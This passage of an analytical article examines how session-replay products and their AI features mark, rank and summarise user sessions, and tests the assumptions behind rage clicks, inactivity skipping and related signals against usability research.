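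Muting takes work, and someone usually has to notice the false positives first. In Fullstory it applies only to future sessions, so old recordings keep their misleading markers. Muting can also hide a real fault, since a "Next" button that breaks after someone mutes it may produce no marker. Fullstory reduces this risk by letting customers mute rage clicks and dead clicks separately, so they can ignore fast clicking on "Next" and still find out when the button stops responding. Sentry's setting turns off both for the same element, which makes sense because its rage clicks are a subset of its dead clicks.

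PostHog recommends checking the replay before treating rage clicks as firm evidence of frustration. This is sensible for a designer with a handful of markers, but less practical for someone who relies on markers to avoid watching replays.

### What an error click can show

An error click is a click followed shortly by an error. The rule checks only this timing, so the marker doesn't show that the click caused the error. It looks like firmer evidence than a rage click because both the click and the error did happen.

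Amplitude's two-second rule can mark a click as an error click when the click had nothing to do with the error. Suppose a visitor clicks "Show sizes" and a menu opens as it should, but a second and a half later a script that runs an advertisement elsewhere on the page fails. Under the rule, the click on "Show sizes" is an error click. The rule can also miss an error that a click did set off. If a click on "Place order" sends a request that takes five seconds to come back, and the code that reads the reply then crashes, the error falls outside the two-second limit.

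Some of the companies' descriptions don't clearly distinguish errors that follow a click from errors caused by it. Microsoft defines click errors as errors that occur after a click, but in the next sentence refers to a click that "results in" an error. Datadog's documentation places the click right before the error, while a Datadog blog post describes error clicks as clicks that "return JavaScript errors". Fullstory's *Using Rage Clicks, Error Clicks, and Dead Clicks*, which introduced the signal, cautions that correlation does not mean causation, and recommends error clicks for finding sessions where a developer can look for the cause.

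To find the error's cause, the developer needs the error itself. Amplitude saves the error's name and its stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when it occurred. If the trace leads to the advertisement, the "Show sizes" button is probably fine. Fullstory shows the error in a console next to the replay, but it records errors only if the customer has left console capture on.

Other failures produce no error to mark. In the declined payment described earlier, the first click on "Pay" brought up a spinning wheel, so it wasn't a dead click. The two clicks, five minutes apart, were also too few and too far apart to meet any of the rage-click rules with published numbers. If the shop's server sent the refusal as an ordinary, successful reply, LogRocket would have no failed request to draw in red. Hotjar's timeline would show two clicks on "Pay" with nothing between them, unless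 a developer had set the site to send its own event whenever a bank refuses a card.

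## How do the products pick which sessions and moments to show?

Timeline markers only help viewers who have already opened a recording. To choose a recording, viewers can filter the list, sort it by a score, or have an AI model read the sessions and report what it finds.

### Filters and playlists

Filters list the sessions that meet conditions set by the viewer. LogRocket's *Session Replay for product, design & marketing* advertises search by user, error, address and more than 50 other options. Hotjar gives the example of people who visited the sign-up page in the past week but didn't sign up. Viewers can save a set of conditions and hide recordings that someone has already played.

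Some players also use the filter during playback. LogRocket lets the viewer step through the matching sessions, and Hotjar's "Jump start" begins each recording at the first action that matched. In PostHog, a saved filter updates as new sessions arrive, while a collection contains only recordings that someone added by hand. According to PostHog's *Finding the replay you need*, most of the work of finding a recording is knowing which field to search. Viewers can also describe what they want and have PostHog's AI assistant build the filter.

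Microsoft's Clarity can suggest which recordings to watch. Microsoft's *Watch what matters* gives the example of a company whose visitors rage-clicked in 23.28% of sessions. Clarity broke the rage clicks down by country, operating system and traffic source, and 51.1% of them came from Windows users in India who had followed a link in one email campaign. The company opened one of those users' recordings and found a broken form field.

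A designer looking for unreported problems gets less help from filters and depends more on the order of the list. Hotjar used to put the newest recordings first. By default, Datadog shows the sessions with the most interaction, errors and frustration signals.

### Scores

Hotjar's relevance score ranks recordings from "Very High" to "Very Low". It uses nine factors: session length, number of pages, number of actions, rage clicks, U-turns, console errors, typing, use of forms, and events sent by the site's own code. Hotjar does not publish the weights. Only rage clicks, U-turns and console errors are signs of trouble, and most of the other factors measure how much the visitor did. A long visit without problems could therefore rank above a short one that failed. Hotjar acknowledges in its announcement of the feature that the most relevant recordings are often longer and contain more actions.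 Longer recordings are a poor fit for viewers who typically watch for 17 seconds.

Hotjar later added separate scores for frustration and engagement. The frustration score uses signals such as U-turns, rage clicks and negative feedback the visitor leaves during the session. Hotjar says the engagement score uses inputs such as session length and the amount of activity, although it says on its help page that the score uses the same factors as relevance. If so, the engagement and relevance scores can differ only in how they weight those factors.

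The frustration score can be no better than the signals it is based on. It would include the shopper's quick look at the delivery price but not the declined payment, unless that customer also left a complaint.

PostHog has a similar activity score, which uses interactions, errors and navigation to estimate how much happens in a recording. In its instructions for an AI assistant that recommends recordings, reproduced in Tessl's *Finding sessions to watch*, PostHog calls the score a solid default but warns that it "rewards raw interaction volume". PostHog tells the assistant to prefer a filter for errors or a key page whenever the viewer has a goal.

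Several products also collect feedback from their users. Clarity asks viewers to rate recordings, though Microsoft's help page doesn't explain what it does with the ratings. LogRocket lets customers mark issues as "high impact", "low impact" or "ignored", and uses those choices to improve later recommendations. This feedback mostly covers what the product has already chosen to show. If a ranking puts a bad session on page 40 of the list, probably nobody will open it and correct the mistake.

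### Automatic highlights

Clarity's Highlights feature picks moments within a recording and plays them as a series of clips. Microsoft's *Turn Long Session Recordings into Short Insights with Clarity Highlights* describes a six-minute recording cut to 90 seconds. The feature selects clips by event, and the events Microsoft lists are JavaScript errors, form inputs, "smart events" (which Clarity detects automatically or a customer defines), and clicks on buttons, text areas and images. Microsoft also says Highlights filters out less significant clicks, but doesn't explain how the feature judges significance or how many seconds it keeps around each event.

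A highlight may explain nothing if its clip is too short. In the declined payment, the bank's refusal appeared forty seconds after the click on "Pay", so a clip that ended ten seconds after the click would show only the spinning wheel.

LogRocket's AI layer, Galileo, has a feature also called Highlights, but it produces text. According to LogRocket's *Galileo Highlights*, it summarises up to ten sessions at a time, with links to the moments each summary describes. In discussing privacy, the company says that Highlights "sees exactly what you would see", meaning that redacted fields stay out of the summary. LogRocket says that the language model in a related feature receives session events, but it's unclear whether the model also receives images.

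Galileo also ranks issues, which are faults or signs that a user is struggling, grouped by LogRocket. An application can have thousands of issues, and LogRocket's *Galileo AI* says the system cuts them to a list of 5 to 25. Importance depends on impact, frequency and years of user feedback, and an issue must occur at least three times before it can count as severe. The severity model uses only generic counts of actions, which protects privacy but prevents it from reading error messages. A separate language model writes the issue titles. In one of LogRocket's examples, "Dead click on Submit button" becomes "Users unable to verify phone numbers during sign-up process".

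A third part of Galileo analyses funnels, the sequences of steps that lead to a purchase or sign-up. It takes a sample of sessions in which the visitor did not finish and sorts them by common behaviour. Datadog's *Usability Issue Detection*, which is still in preview, analyses every session that matches the funnel, including those where the visitor finished, because someone can run into trouble and still buy. If the customer's second click on "Pay" had gone through, only Datadog's analysis, of the two, would have included the session.

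### AI systems that read whole sessions

A language model can read a session as a list of events, which takes little compute but leaves out much of what was on the screen. Fullstory's *AI Session Summary API* works this way. The list can include clicks, typing, navigation, errors and frustration signals, and the customer chooses which types to send and how much of the session to keep. In Fullstory's example for a support desk, the model receives the last 200 events, excluding console and network errors. Its instructions are to summarise any issues, including "errors", which it would have to infer from the remaining events, such as error clicks.

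PostHog has four tools that review sessions automatically. Three of them use events, and only Replay Vision analyzes the replay as video, according to PostHog's *Getting a robot to watch for you*. PostHog's engineers first tried giving a model the rrweb log itself. *Multimodal models need video. We froze time to give it to them*, also from PostHog, explains why this failed. A log can run to many megabytes, and to work out what was on the screen, the model would have to apply every change, as the replay player does, and then lay out the page, as a browser does. From the log, the model can detect that a button gained the label `is-disabled`, but not that the button turned grey and slid under a cookie banner.

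PostHog therefore plays each recording in a browser and saves the playback as video. In the first version, the browser and the program capturing its frames ran independently, so when the server was busy, one fell behind the other and the videos froze or skipped. PostHog fixed this by replacing the page's clock with one that advances one frame each time the program captures a frame, so a busy server now slows the job without changing the video.

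A PostHog customer sets up a "scanner", which consists mainly of a question and a set of filters. The scanner can give a yes-or-no answer, a score, a category or a summary. According to PostHog's *Replay Vision*, the company renders the recording as a sped-up video and sends it to one of Google's Gemini models. The model can then retrieve the events around the moments that matter for its answer, along with any failed or slow network requests the recording captured. It returns the answer with a key moment and a judgement of how worthwhile the session is to watch.

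PostHog trims inactive periods before rendering the video, which could undo some of the benefit of using video. PostHog's *Replay Vision watches the session recordings you never will* says that scanners catch spinners that never resolve, but a visitor waiting for a spinner may not touch the mouse. If PostHog's trimming depends on input events, as most inactivity skipping does, it could remove both the wait and the "payment declined" message before the model receives the video. Asking for the events and failed requests around the clicks on "Pay" might not help, because the declined payment may not appear among them.

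The system also scans only some recordings. PostHog's *Troubleshooting* says that the automatic scan skips recordings that are shorter than 15 seconds or have less than 10 seconds or more than an hour of activity. By default, a new scanner set up in the editor covers roughly the top 65% of sessions by activity score, and customers can narrow this to the top 25%. PostHog's *Creating scanners* advises including all recordings when looking for people who give up or drift away, because a stricter setting would skip these sessions, which look uneventful.

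Cost is the main reason to scan only some recordings. The default model costs about five cents per recording. PostHog says that a moderately busy product generates tens of thousands of recordings a day, and scanning 20,000 a day would cost $1,000. PostHog also says that Replay Vision scanned 1.29 million recordings in the three weeks after launch. At the capture rate PostHog reported, its customers would have made about 580 million web recordings in that time, so the scanners covered roughly 0.2%, close to the share that people open. But the product was new, and many customers had probably not tried it.

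Fullstory's Agentic Session Review lets an AI agent look up parts of a session as it needs them. Fullstory's announcement of the underlying product described this as navigating structured data about what happened, in what order and on which element. According to Haberle's *Agentic Session Review*, the agent starts with a compact map of the session, requests a screenshot and a text description of the page at a chosen moment, and then adds network and console logs if it needs them. This avoids paying to process the whole visit as images, but the agent has to guess from the map which moments need a screenshot.

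In an example from Fullstory's *Friction signal to visual session investigation*, a list of frustration signals shows that 412 users rage-clicked "Apply Promo Code". The agent opens one of their sessions and compares the page before and after the click. After the click, a green message reads "Promo applied", but the total is still $84.00 and a small grey line gives the discount as $0.00. A list of clicks would not have included the message or the amounts. However, the agent's two accounts of the session disagree, since the first has the visitor clicking "Apply" six more times after the first click and the second describes only five.

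The investigation also began with an ordinary rage-click count. An agent that starts this way will examine the problems the old rules detect, in more detail than a person would have time for, but it has no reason to open a session without frustration signals.

### How accurate are they?

Haberle, Fullstory's vice president of product marketing, says that people are "categorically worse" than agents at watching sessions, but gives no measurements. PostHog is more cautious, warning in its documentation that the model tends to make something up when a session is ambiguous. It advises customers to ask about visible behaviour and to tell the model what to answer when it is unsure. The model also rates its own confidence, so a high rating doesn't show that the answer is right.

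*Our session replays are opening their own pull requests* describes PostHog's own use of a scanner that checks whether people did what they came to do. In two weeks it read about 3,400 sessions and sent about 1,850 signals to the company's AI agents, more than one for every two sessions. PostHog calls it an open question whether half is the right number. Some signals were clearly useful. On 1 July, two people rage-clicked a menu that closed as soon as it opened, and an agent drafted a fix for human review within 83 minutes of the first incident. But PostHog doesn't report how many signals were false alarms, or how many struggling visitors the scanner missed.

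The nearest thing to an outside test is a newsletter article, *I Asked LogRocket and PostHog the Same 10 Questions About My Site*, which scored Galileo 47 out of 50 and PostHog's general AI assistant 28. The site had only about 30 recorded sessions, one person did the scoring, and LogRocket sponsors the newsletter. PostHog's error capture was off, as it is by default, which lowered its score on the questions about bugs. The test didn't cover Replay Vision.

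Galileo gave one of its best answers when asked where users hesitated longest. It found a visitor who, according to the article, stared at a $5,000 price for four minutes and 15 seconds before leaving. Most players would skip or speed through such a pause. The example shows that Galileo can find a long pause on request, but it can't show that the visitor was looking at the price, or even at the screen.

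Academic studies have tested models on a related task, finding design flaws in an interface. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), the model worked from screenshots and identified only 21.2% of the issues that human experts found. It also reported 27 new issues and several false positives. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), a model outperformed the experts, finding 73% and 77% of the issues in two apps, against 57% and 63% for five experts combined. Both studies are old for this technology.

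More recent work uses recordings. In *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues gave a model screen recordings of people doing set tasks in two applications. Software engineers found the model's suggestions useful, but their opinions don't measure how many real problems it missed. The same group then tested 16 product configurators, which are websites where customers choose a product's features. In *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), they conclude that the model reliably identifies issues but that people still need to check the results.

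These experiments give the model a task description or a list of design criteria, but a replay product often has to infer what an unknown visitor wanted. A better test would have people watch a random sample of real sessions in full and note every problem, then count how many of those problems each product finds.

### PostHog's concentration rule

A scanner judges one session at a time. PostHog also has an agent that looks for patterns across sessions, and its published instructions, PostHog's *Signals scout*, are unusually specific about what it should ignore. The agent checks that recordings are still arriving and looks for places where friction has become concentrated. The instructions treat friction spread thinly across a site as normal and compare each page with its own history. For rage clicks, the procedure is roughly this:

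1. The agent counts rage clicks on each page over 14 days. It replaces numbers in the address with a placeholder, so that `/orders/123` and `/orders/456` count as one page.
2. It compares the last 24 hours with the daily average for the 13 days before. A page qualifies if the recent count is at least about three times the average.
3. It requires at least about ten sessions and five people in those 24 hours.
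4. It finds the element that people clicked, and checks the same sessions for dead clicks, quick returns and errors after a click.
5. It reports the problem, with two or three example recordings, if its confidence is at least 0.65. Otherwise it may save a note for its next run.

If *t* is the 14-day total and *c* is the count for the last 24 hours, the second step requires *c* to be at least 3 × (*t* − *c*) / 13. For example, a page that had 130 rage clicks over the earlier 13 days, or ten a day, just qualifies if it has 30 in the last day. If the agent had included the last day in the average, the spike would have raised the average to 11.4. The 30 clicks would then have been only 2.6 times the average, and the page would not have qualified.

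This procedure is good at finding something that broke recently on a busy page. The instructions give the example of a "Pay now" button whose rage clicks rose from 9 a day to 110, made by 23 people. The procedure also reduces several of the false positives that individual markers produce. A calendar's "Next" button may attract many rage clicks every day, but their number rarely triples. If the agent learns that a page is a drawing canvas, it records this and requires console errors before investigating rapid clicks there again. It also checks whether rage clicks have simply risen along with traffic.

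The agent ignores one person's bad session, however severe, because its instructions class a single frustrated user as "empathy material, not an anomaly". PostHog also tells a companion agent, which monitors the scanners' answers, to look for shifts across many sessions and not for "a single loud session". This keeps a visitor with a broken mouse from setting off an alert, but it also excludes a fault that affects only one important customer or a rare combination of settings.

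Small sites are unlikely to meet the minimums. The median company in PostHog's viewing study made fewer than four recordings a day. PostHog also counts rage clicks in sessions it didn't record, but that company won't have ten sessions with rage clicks on one page in a day unless it records only a fraction of its traffic. Even on PostHog's own busy site, the menu that closed itself produced signals from only two people before an agent fixed it, and the concentration rule would have discarded those signals. PostHog caught the fault because it also accepts signals from single sessions, but as a result that scanner flags about half of what it reads.

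The agent can also miss old problems. A button that has been broken for months may get 50 rage clicks every day, and the agent won't report it because 50 is its normal level. New faults can also raise the average quickly enough to be missed. If a page goes from 10 rage clicks a day to 40 and stays there, it exceeds the threshold on the first day and again on the second, when 40 is 3.25 times the average. By the third day the average has risen to 14.6 and the ratio has fallen to 2.7, so an agent that first checks the page then will find nothing to report.

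## What do these conventions assume about important moments, and does that hold for people?

Skipping, marking and ranking all depend on a guess about where the important moments of a visit fall. The products differ in detail, but their guesses come down to five assumptions:

| Assumption | Product rules that depend on it |
| --- | --- |
| A stretch without input holds nothing worth seeing | Players skip or speed through gaps between input events |
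| What matters is an input or its immediate result | Hotjar puts icons at clicks and page visits; Amplitude links an error to a click for two seconds |
| Trouble shows in the body's behaviour or in a software error | Rage clicks, thrashed cursors and error clicks |
| A moment missed in one session recurs in others | LogRocket calls an issue severe only after three occurrences; PostHog's agent sets aside a single frustrated user |
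| The viewer is judging the product and not the visitor | Fullstory takes a rage click as a sign that the site should change |

Hardly any research tests these assumptions on session replay. Most of the evidence comes from usability tests, studies of web search, and attempts to detect emotion from how people use a mouse.

### A stretch without input holds nothing worth seeing

When Hotjar announced its new timeline, it said viewers could skip the periods when a user "went to make a cup of tea", and added "presumably". That qualification is fair, because the log contains only a gap and no record of what the user was doing.

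People who are hard at work can leave long gaps between actions. Halfaker and colleagues found that the typical gap was 104 seconds between two searches in one visit to AOL, just under two minutes between two edits by a Wikipedia editor, and about six and a half minutes between two saved changes to OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers draw. They write that editors spend that time typing, copying details from references and reading other people's arguments, among other things. A replay tool would log the typing as input, but much of the reading would look idle.

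A better threshold would not solve this. The valley that Halfaker and colleagues found at around an hour separates one visit from the next, not reading from absence within a visit. *What's in a Session* (2010), however, examined the times between individual users' web requests and concluded that no delay was really unusual for a user, so a simple timeout could not define a session. Neither study supports a natural dividing line at ten seconds, the default in rrweb's player.

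Some pauses are signs of a usability problem. Akers, Jeffries and colleagues (2012), in *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications*, studied people building models in SketchUp, a 3D drawing program. One participant cut a hole in an object, then spent ten seconds checking that the cut had worked, because the surface visible through the hole looked much like the material around it. The researchers learned of this only because the participant reported it. They also argue that when people can't work out a plan, they generally wander through menus or pause for a long time. If so, an idle-time rule will tend to hide the moments when a visitor doesn't know what to do next.

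It would help if software could distinguish a person who is stuck from one who is thinking. Ellemose, Wanner and colleagues (2026), in *The Frustrometer*, tested this with 14 students who answered 15 questions using interactive charts. Instruments recorded their gaze, pupils, heart rate, skin conductance, head position and mouse movements. The researchers marked the stretches when a participant was stuck and trained a neural network to recognise them. It was right about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Most of the useful information came from gaze and mouse movement, and a version that used only mouse data was nearly as accurate.

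This result is encouraging because replay tools already record the mouse, but a classifier that is wrong three times in ten is a poor basis for deciding what to hide. The study was also small, and all the participants were in their twenties and taking a class on charts. Ellemose and colleagues cite earlier work by Safaei and colleagues in which hesitation and pauses helped a model detect frustration. Inactivity skipping assumes that pauses contain nothing useful.

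Much of the skipped time is probably unimportant, such as when a visitor leaves to make tea, and none of this shows that most of it matters. The direct test would be to take a random sample of skipped stretches, ask the visitors what they were doing, and count how many stretches held something a designer would want to know. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Until someone does, inactivity skipping is a sensible way to save time, but its error rate is unknown.

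### What matters is an input or its immediate result

The best evidence for this assumption comes from the same SketchUp study. Akers and colleagues tested whether undo and erase events could lead an evaluator to the places where people had trouble. They gave 35 participants 15 minutes to build a model of a bridge or a room. The software logged every undo and erase, and participants pressed a "Report an Issue" button whenever they noticed a problem. A program then cut a clip of about 20 seconds around each event, and the participants watched their clips in pairs and explained what had happened. The researchers identified 95 distinct problems from these explanations, and three people who knew SketchUp well rated each one's severity.

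The undo and erase clips led to 23 of the 25 severe problems, and the participants' own reports led to 22. The researchers repeated the experiment with 24 people retouching photographs in Adobe Photoshop, this time with only undo clips. The clips and the reports each led to 14 of the 19 severe problems. Across problems of every severity, the clips revealed 66 of 106 and the reports 76. So a viewer who watched only the moments marked by an input such as undo would have seen a large share of the problems.

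Part of this success came from the length of the clips. In SketchUp, 35 of the 215 instances of trouble were unrelated to the event that triggered the clip but happened to fall within the same 20 seconds, so difficulties seem to cluster. A replay player that starts at a marker would skip the ten seconds before it, where the cause is likely to be.

The totals of 25 and 19 include only problems that at least one of the methods found. To see what both might have missed, the researchers ran a third experiment, in which a professional moderator asked 24 other people to think aloud while doing the same Photoshop tasks. Professional evaluators then looked for problems in the think-aloud sessions and in the undo clips. Of the 106 problems that the researchers could sort by type, the evaluators found 61 only in the think-aloud sessions, 32 only in the undo clips, and 13 in both.

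The comparison wasn't quite even, since the people who thought aloud had 25 minutes for the task and the others had 15. But the two methods also found different kinds of problem. Undo clips did about as well as thinking aloud at revealing trouble with choosing settings, carrying out actions and understanding what the program had done, but much worse at revealing trouble with finding a feature. Akers, Simpson and colleagues had expected this in their 2009 paper on the SketchUp experiment, *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems*. Someone who can't find the right tool hasn't yet done anything to undo. All three problems with forming a strategy came from people thinking aloud, though three is too few to prove much.

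The website equivalent is a visitor who wants to know whether a shop accepts returns, looks over the page, doesn't see a link and leaves. The visitor may never click anything, so the timeline would show only a page visit and perhaps a scroll.

Event-based viewing does save expert time. With two participants at a time, the undo method took 35 minutes of expert time for each distinct problem, compared with 40 for thinking aloud. The researchers estimated that with eight participants at a time it would be about twice as efficient as thinking aloud. A company with thousands of recordings might reasonably accept a method that misses some kinds of problem if it finds the others in half the expert time.

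But backtracking is harder to interpret on websites. The SketchUp researchers gave everyone a fixed goal, since people who choose their own goals may undo something just because they changed their minds. Website visitors nearly always choose their own goals. Akers and colleagues warn that in web search, going back can be a natural part of making sense of the results. A U-turn, the closest web equivalent of an undo, is therefore weaker evidence of trouble than an undo in Photoshop.

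A replay viewer also lacks the participants' explanations. In early trials, Akers and colleagues tried to identify problems from screen video alone, but it didn't give them enough context. Even with the participants' commentary, they discarded 25 of 353 clips in SketchUp and 42 of 255 in Photoshop because they couldn't tell what had gone wrong. A session replay is in effect a screen video with no commentary, so an event marker may take the viewer to the right moment without making the problem clear.

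Search engines provide a different kind of counterexample, because a good result can remove the need for any input. *When no clicks are good news* (Castillo, Gionis and colleagues, 2010), a talk from Yahoo's research laboratories, gives the example of a search engine that displays the answer at the top of the results page. The user reads it and leaves satisfied, so the share of searches with a click goes down.

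Treating every search without a click as a failure would also be wrong. In *Predicting Searcher Frustration*, Feild, Allan and Jones gave 30 people at the University of Massachusetts hard search tasks, such as naming three American bridges that had collapsed since 2007. Participants rated their frustration from one to five after each search. One of the simplest rules the researchers tried was to predict frustration whenever the user clicked on nothing, which was right 57% of the time. Predicting frustration after every search was right 44% of the time, so never predicting it would have been right 56% of the time, only about one percentage point less than the click rule.

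### Trouble shows in the body's behaviour or in a software error

The industry argues that frustration signals are less ambiguous than other measures. According to PPC Land, a visitor who leaves at once may have found what they wanted, but a rage click rarely means anything good. Calendars and quantity buttons are exceptions, because people click them repeatedly in normal use. Even if the claim were true, it would show only that the marked sessions were bad, not how many bad sessions had no mark.

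A rough calculation suggests that rage clicks miss most bad sessions. In Clarity's benchmark, 0.31% of home and garden sessions had a rage click. If only one session in twenty went badly, and every rage click fell in one of those, rage clicks would still mark at most about 6% of the bad sessions. Dead clicks appeared in 6.42% of sessions, so they could in principle mark every bad session, but only if there were hardly any false positives.

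No published study seems to have compared a vendor's rule for rage clicks or dead clicks with what visitors say they felt. *Machine Learning to Predict Digital Frustration from Clickstream Data* (Joseph, 2025) used rules, rather than shoppers' reports, to label sessions in an online fashion shop as frustrated. A session received the label if it met one of five rules, such as a quick burst of events on one page, a U-turn within two seconds, or items added to the basket and then removed without a purchase. The best model predicted these labels with about 91% accuracy, which shows that a computer can reproduce the rules from the sequence of actions but doesn't show whether the rules are right.

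One of those rules, "long wandering", applied to more than four-fifths of the sessions labelled as frustrated. It covers any visit of over 20 minutes with at least five product pages and no purchase. Some of those shoppers were surely struggling, but others may have been browsing for pleasure.

The closest thing to a check on rule-based markers comes from accessibility research. In *Dynamic detection of accessibility smells*, Durgam, Grigera and Garrido used rules to detect behaviour that might mean a web page was hard for people with disabilities to use. Of the 100 events they detected, 64 pointed to a real problem, 19 did not, and 17 were unclear. Between 64% and 81% of the markers were correct, depending on how the unclear ones are counted, which would be useful to a designer. But this figure only measures false alarms, and a rule that raises few of them can still miss nearly all the accessibility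 problems.

Akers and colleagues found that false alarms depend heavily on what else people use an action for. In SketchUp, 27% of the undo and erase clips were false alarms, meaning they contained no problem, and all of these came from erasing. Some participants had drawn temporary lines to align objects and then erased them, which is a sign of skill. In Photoshop, where the researchers used only undo as a marker, the false-alarm rate was 4.9%. Rapid clicking is more like erasing than undoing, because people do it for several good reasons.

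Thrashed cursors are similarly hard to interpret. Fullstory says an erratic mouse can mean the customer was confused, lost or waiting for a page to load. A designer could fix the first two by rewriting the page, while the third may need a faster server. Counts of signals can be just as ambiguous. According to PPC Land, Fullstory reported that rage clicks rose by about 25% on Cyber Monday in 2023, while dead clicks and error messages rose by only a few per cent. Slow pages or hurried shoppers might explain this.

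#### What people are frustrated about

Participants in the search study most often said they were frustrated because the results were off topic or too general, the search took more effort than expected, they couldn't confirm an answer, or the answer didn't seem to exist. These are problems with the content rather than software errors, since the pages loaded and the links worked.

Frustration was also common among people who succeeded. Participants reported at least slight frustration after about half of all searches. They rated 131 of 211 tasks as highly successful, but still reported some frustration with 46 of those. This supports Datadog's decision to analyse completed purchases as well as abandoned ones.

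Feild and colleagues also compared models that detect frustration from physical sensors with models that detect it from a log of searches and page visits. The sensors were a camera that analysed facial expressions, a mouse that measured how hard people gripped it, and a chair that measured how they sat. They scored each model on how well it ranked each person's frustrated searches above their other searches, with 1 as a perfect score. The best sensor model scored 0.66 and the best log model 0.87.

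The researchers had expected the sensors to outperform the logs, and suggest that people may have stayed composed because others were working in the same room. They tested the models on only ten people, one of whom never reported any frustration. The log model was simple, using only the length of the latest query, the average length of its words, the time taken on the task, the number of actions in it, and the number of pages the person usually visited per task. These measures build up slowly, unlike a burst of clicks. A replay that skips pauses also makes one of them, the time taken, harder to judge.

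#### Moods and mice

Most studies of mouse movement and emotion have reported a link, but nearly all put people in a laboratory, deliberately changed their mood, and gave them a standard task. Freihaut and Göritz (2024), in *Show me how you use your mouse*, tested the idea in everyday life. For 14 days, an app on 179 people's computers recorded their mouse use once an hour, during five minutes of ordinary use and then a short clicking task. After each recording, participants rated how positive and how calm they felt. The study collected 10,760 sets of measurements.

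Mouse data was almost no help in predicting mood. A model given only each participant's identity, which let it predict their usual mood, explained 58% of the variation in how positive people felt. Adding mouse data from ordinary use lowered that to 47%, probably because the model had fitted random noise. For calmness, the figure dropped from 52% to 44%. Freihaut and Göritz also reanalysed an earlier study of 70 office workers that had found a link between stress and mouse movement, but they could not use that link to predict stress reliably in new data.

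This is the strongest evidence against reading feelings from a cursor, but it concerns general mood. The study wasn't designed to detect a sudden change when something goes wrong, which a thrashed-cursor rule is meant to detect, and its participants were mostly calm and cheerful. Ellemose and colleagues did find a useful signal in mouse data, but they were trying to detect when a person was stuck on a known task. The two results are compatible if mouse data reflects something about progress through a task and very little about emotion. In that case, "frustration signal" is a misleading name even when the signal is useful.

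### A moment missed in one session recurs in others

These conventions assume that problems recur, so a viewer who misses something in one recording may see it in the next. If an error click looks serious, Fullstory suggests searching for every session with error clicks around the same event. This assumption makes the conventions' other errors tolerable, since a player can hide many moments without much harm if each problem keeps coming back.

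Suppose each session has an independent probability *p* of containing a particular problem. A viewer who watches *n* sessions in full will see the problem at least once with probability `1 − (1 − p)^n`. If *p* is 0.1, watching 20 sessions gives a probability of about 88%. If a condensed view shows the problem only half the time, the effective *p* falls to 0.05 and the probability falls to about 64%. The viewer would then have to watch about 41 sessions to get back to 88%.

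Whether condensing is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves. Skipping cut the replay of the visit with the declined payment from twelve minutes to about seven. At those lengths, 20 full visits take four hours to watch and 41 condensed ones take nearly five, so the viewer would do better to watch fewer visits at normal speed. For half-hour visits with two minutes of activity, 20 full ones take ten hours and 41 condensed ones take well under two, so condensing is much the better choice even though it hides half of what matters.

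Few people watch that much. PostHog's median viewer opened 12 replays in three months. Watching 12 full replays would give a 72% chance of seeing the one-in-ten problem, compared with 46% for 12 condensed ones.

#### How often problems really recur

Usability researchers have long disagreed about the right value of *p*, the chance that a given participant will reveal the average problem. A well-known rule of thumb holds that five participants reveal 85% of the problems, which requires *p* to be nearly one in three. Akers and colleagues got much lower values in SketchUp, 4.2% with undo and erase clips and 5.5% when they added the participants' own reports. At those rates, it would take about 45 and 34 people respectively to reach 85%. They cite a study of four web applications by Spool and Schroeder in which *p* was around 10%, which would require about 18 people.

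These figures came from people working on one of two set tasks, which makes problems more likely to recur. Even so, the 215 instances of trouble in SketchUp came from 95 distinct problems, so each problem occurred on average only a little more than twice among 35 people. Visitors to a large website have far more varied goals.

An average also hides rare problems. If half of a site's problems each occur in 19% of sessions and the other half each occur in 1%, the average is still 10%, as in the first calculation. A viewer who watches 20 full sessions will find nearly 99% of the common problems but only 18% of the rare ones, which is 58% of the total rather than 88%. The rare half may include the most expensive faults.

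#### When the same rule hides the same thing

The 64% figure is correct only if the condensed view loses moments at random, independently each time. But players follow fixed rules, and a rule that hides a moment in one session will probably hide it in the next. Customers nearly always stop using the mouse when they reach for a phone to approve a payment, so the player keeps speeding through the bank's refusal. Similarly, an undo-based method will keep missing people who can't find a feature, no matter how many of them it records.

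The next table compares the two cases for a site where every problem occurs in 10% of sessions. In the first case, the condensed view omits half of all occurrences at random. In the second, it shows every occurrence of half the problems and none of the rest.

| Share of problems the viewer sees at least once | 20 sessions | 41 sessions | 100 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full view | 88% | 99% | Over 99% |
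| Condensed view, random losses | 64% | 88% | 99% |
| Condensed view, the same problems always lost | 44% | 49% | 50% |

Viewers can make up for random losses by watching more sessions, but if the losses are systematic, they can watch a hundred sessions and still know nothing about half of what goes wrong. Real products fall somewhere in between, since one customer in the payment example might fidget with the mouse and break up the gap. But most players and detectors use fixed rules, which suggests that their losses are often closer to the systematic case in the bottom row.

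Sorting sessions by frustration signals adds to the effect. Among the top-ranked sessions, *p* is higher than on the whole site for problems that cause rage clicks, and may be lower for problems that cause no signal.

The recurrence argument also fails when the viewer needs to understand one particular session. If a customer complains about a failed order and the condensed view has a 50% chance of showing why, the support worker has a 50% chance of missing the cause. Other customers' sessions may reveal a similar fault, but they can't establish what happened to this customer. The support worker can watch the recording again with skipping off, but first has to suspect that something is missing.

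### The viewer is judging the product and not the visitor

Fullstory says a rage click signals that the site didn't react as the customer wanted or expected, and that the company might want to change it. Hotjar describes a painful recording of one of its own users as useful for building empathy and making product decisions. Both companies use the visitor's behaviour to evaluate the website.

Usability testers have good reasons for this attitude. People tend to blame themselves when they have trouble with software, even if they've been told not to. Akers and colleagues stressed repeatedly that they were testing the software, not the participants. They then asked why participants hadn't reported some of the problems that the undo and erase clips revealed. Self-blame accounted for 30 of the 52 explanations in SketchUp and 19 of the 49 in Photoshop. The researchers point out that people are unreliable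 judges of their own motives, but a company that relied on complaints would probably miss many faults that it could fix. Recordings help because they don't depend on the visitor's opinion of who was to blame.

The person watching still has to decide what counts as a fault in the product. When Akers and colleagues trained three professional evaluators, two at first dismissed as false alarms many of the difficulties that people had while learning Photoshop. The researchers had to remind them that software should be easy to learn. The researchers made a similar judgment themselves when they left out one participant who was so lost that her problems were closer to not knowing how to use a mouse.

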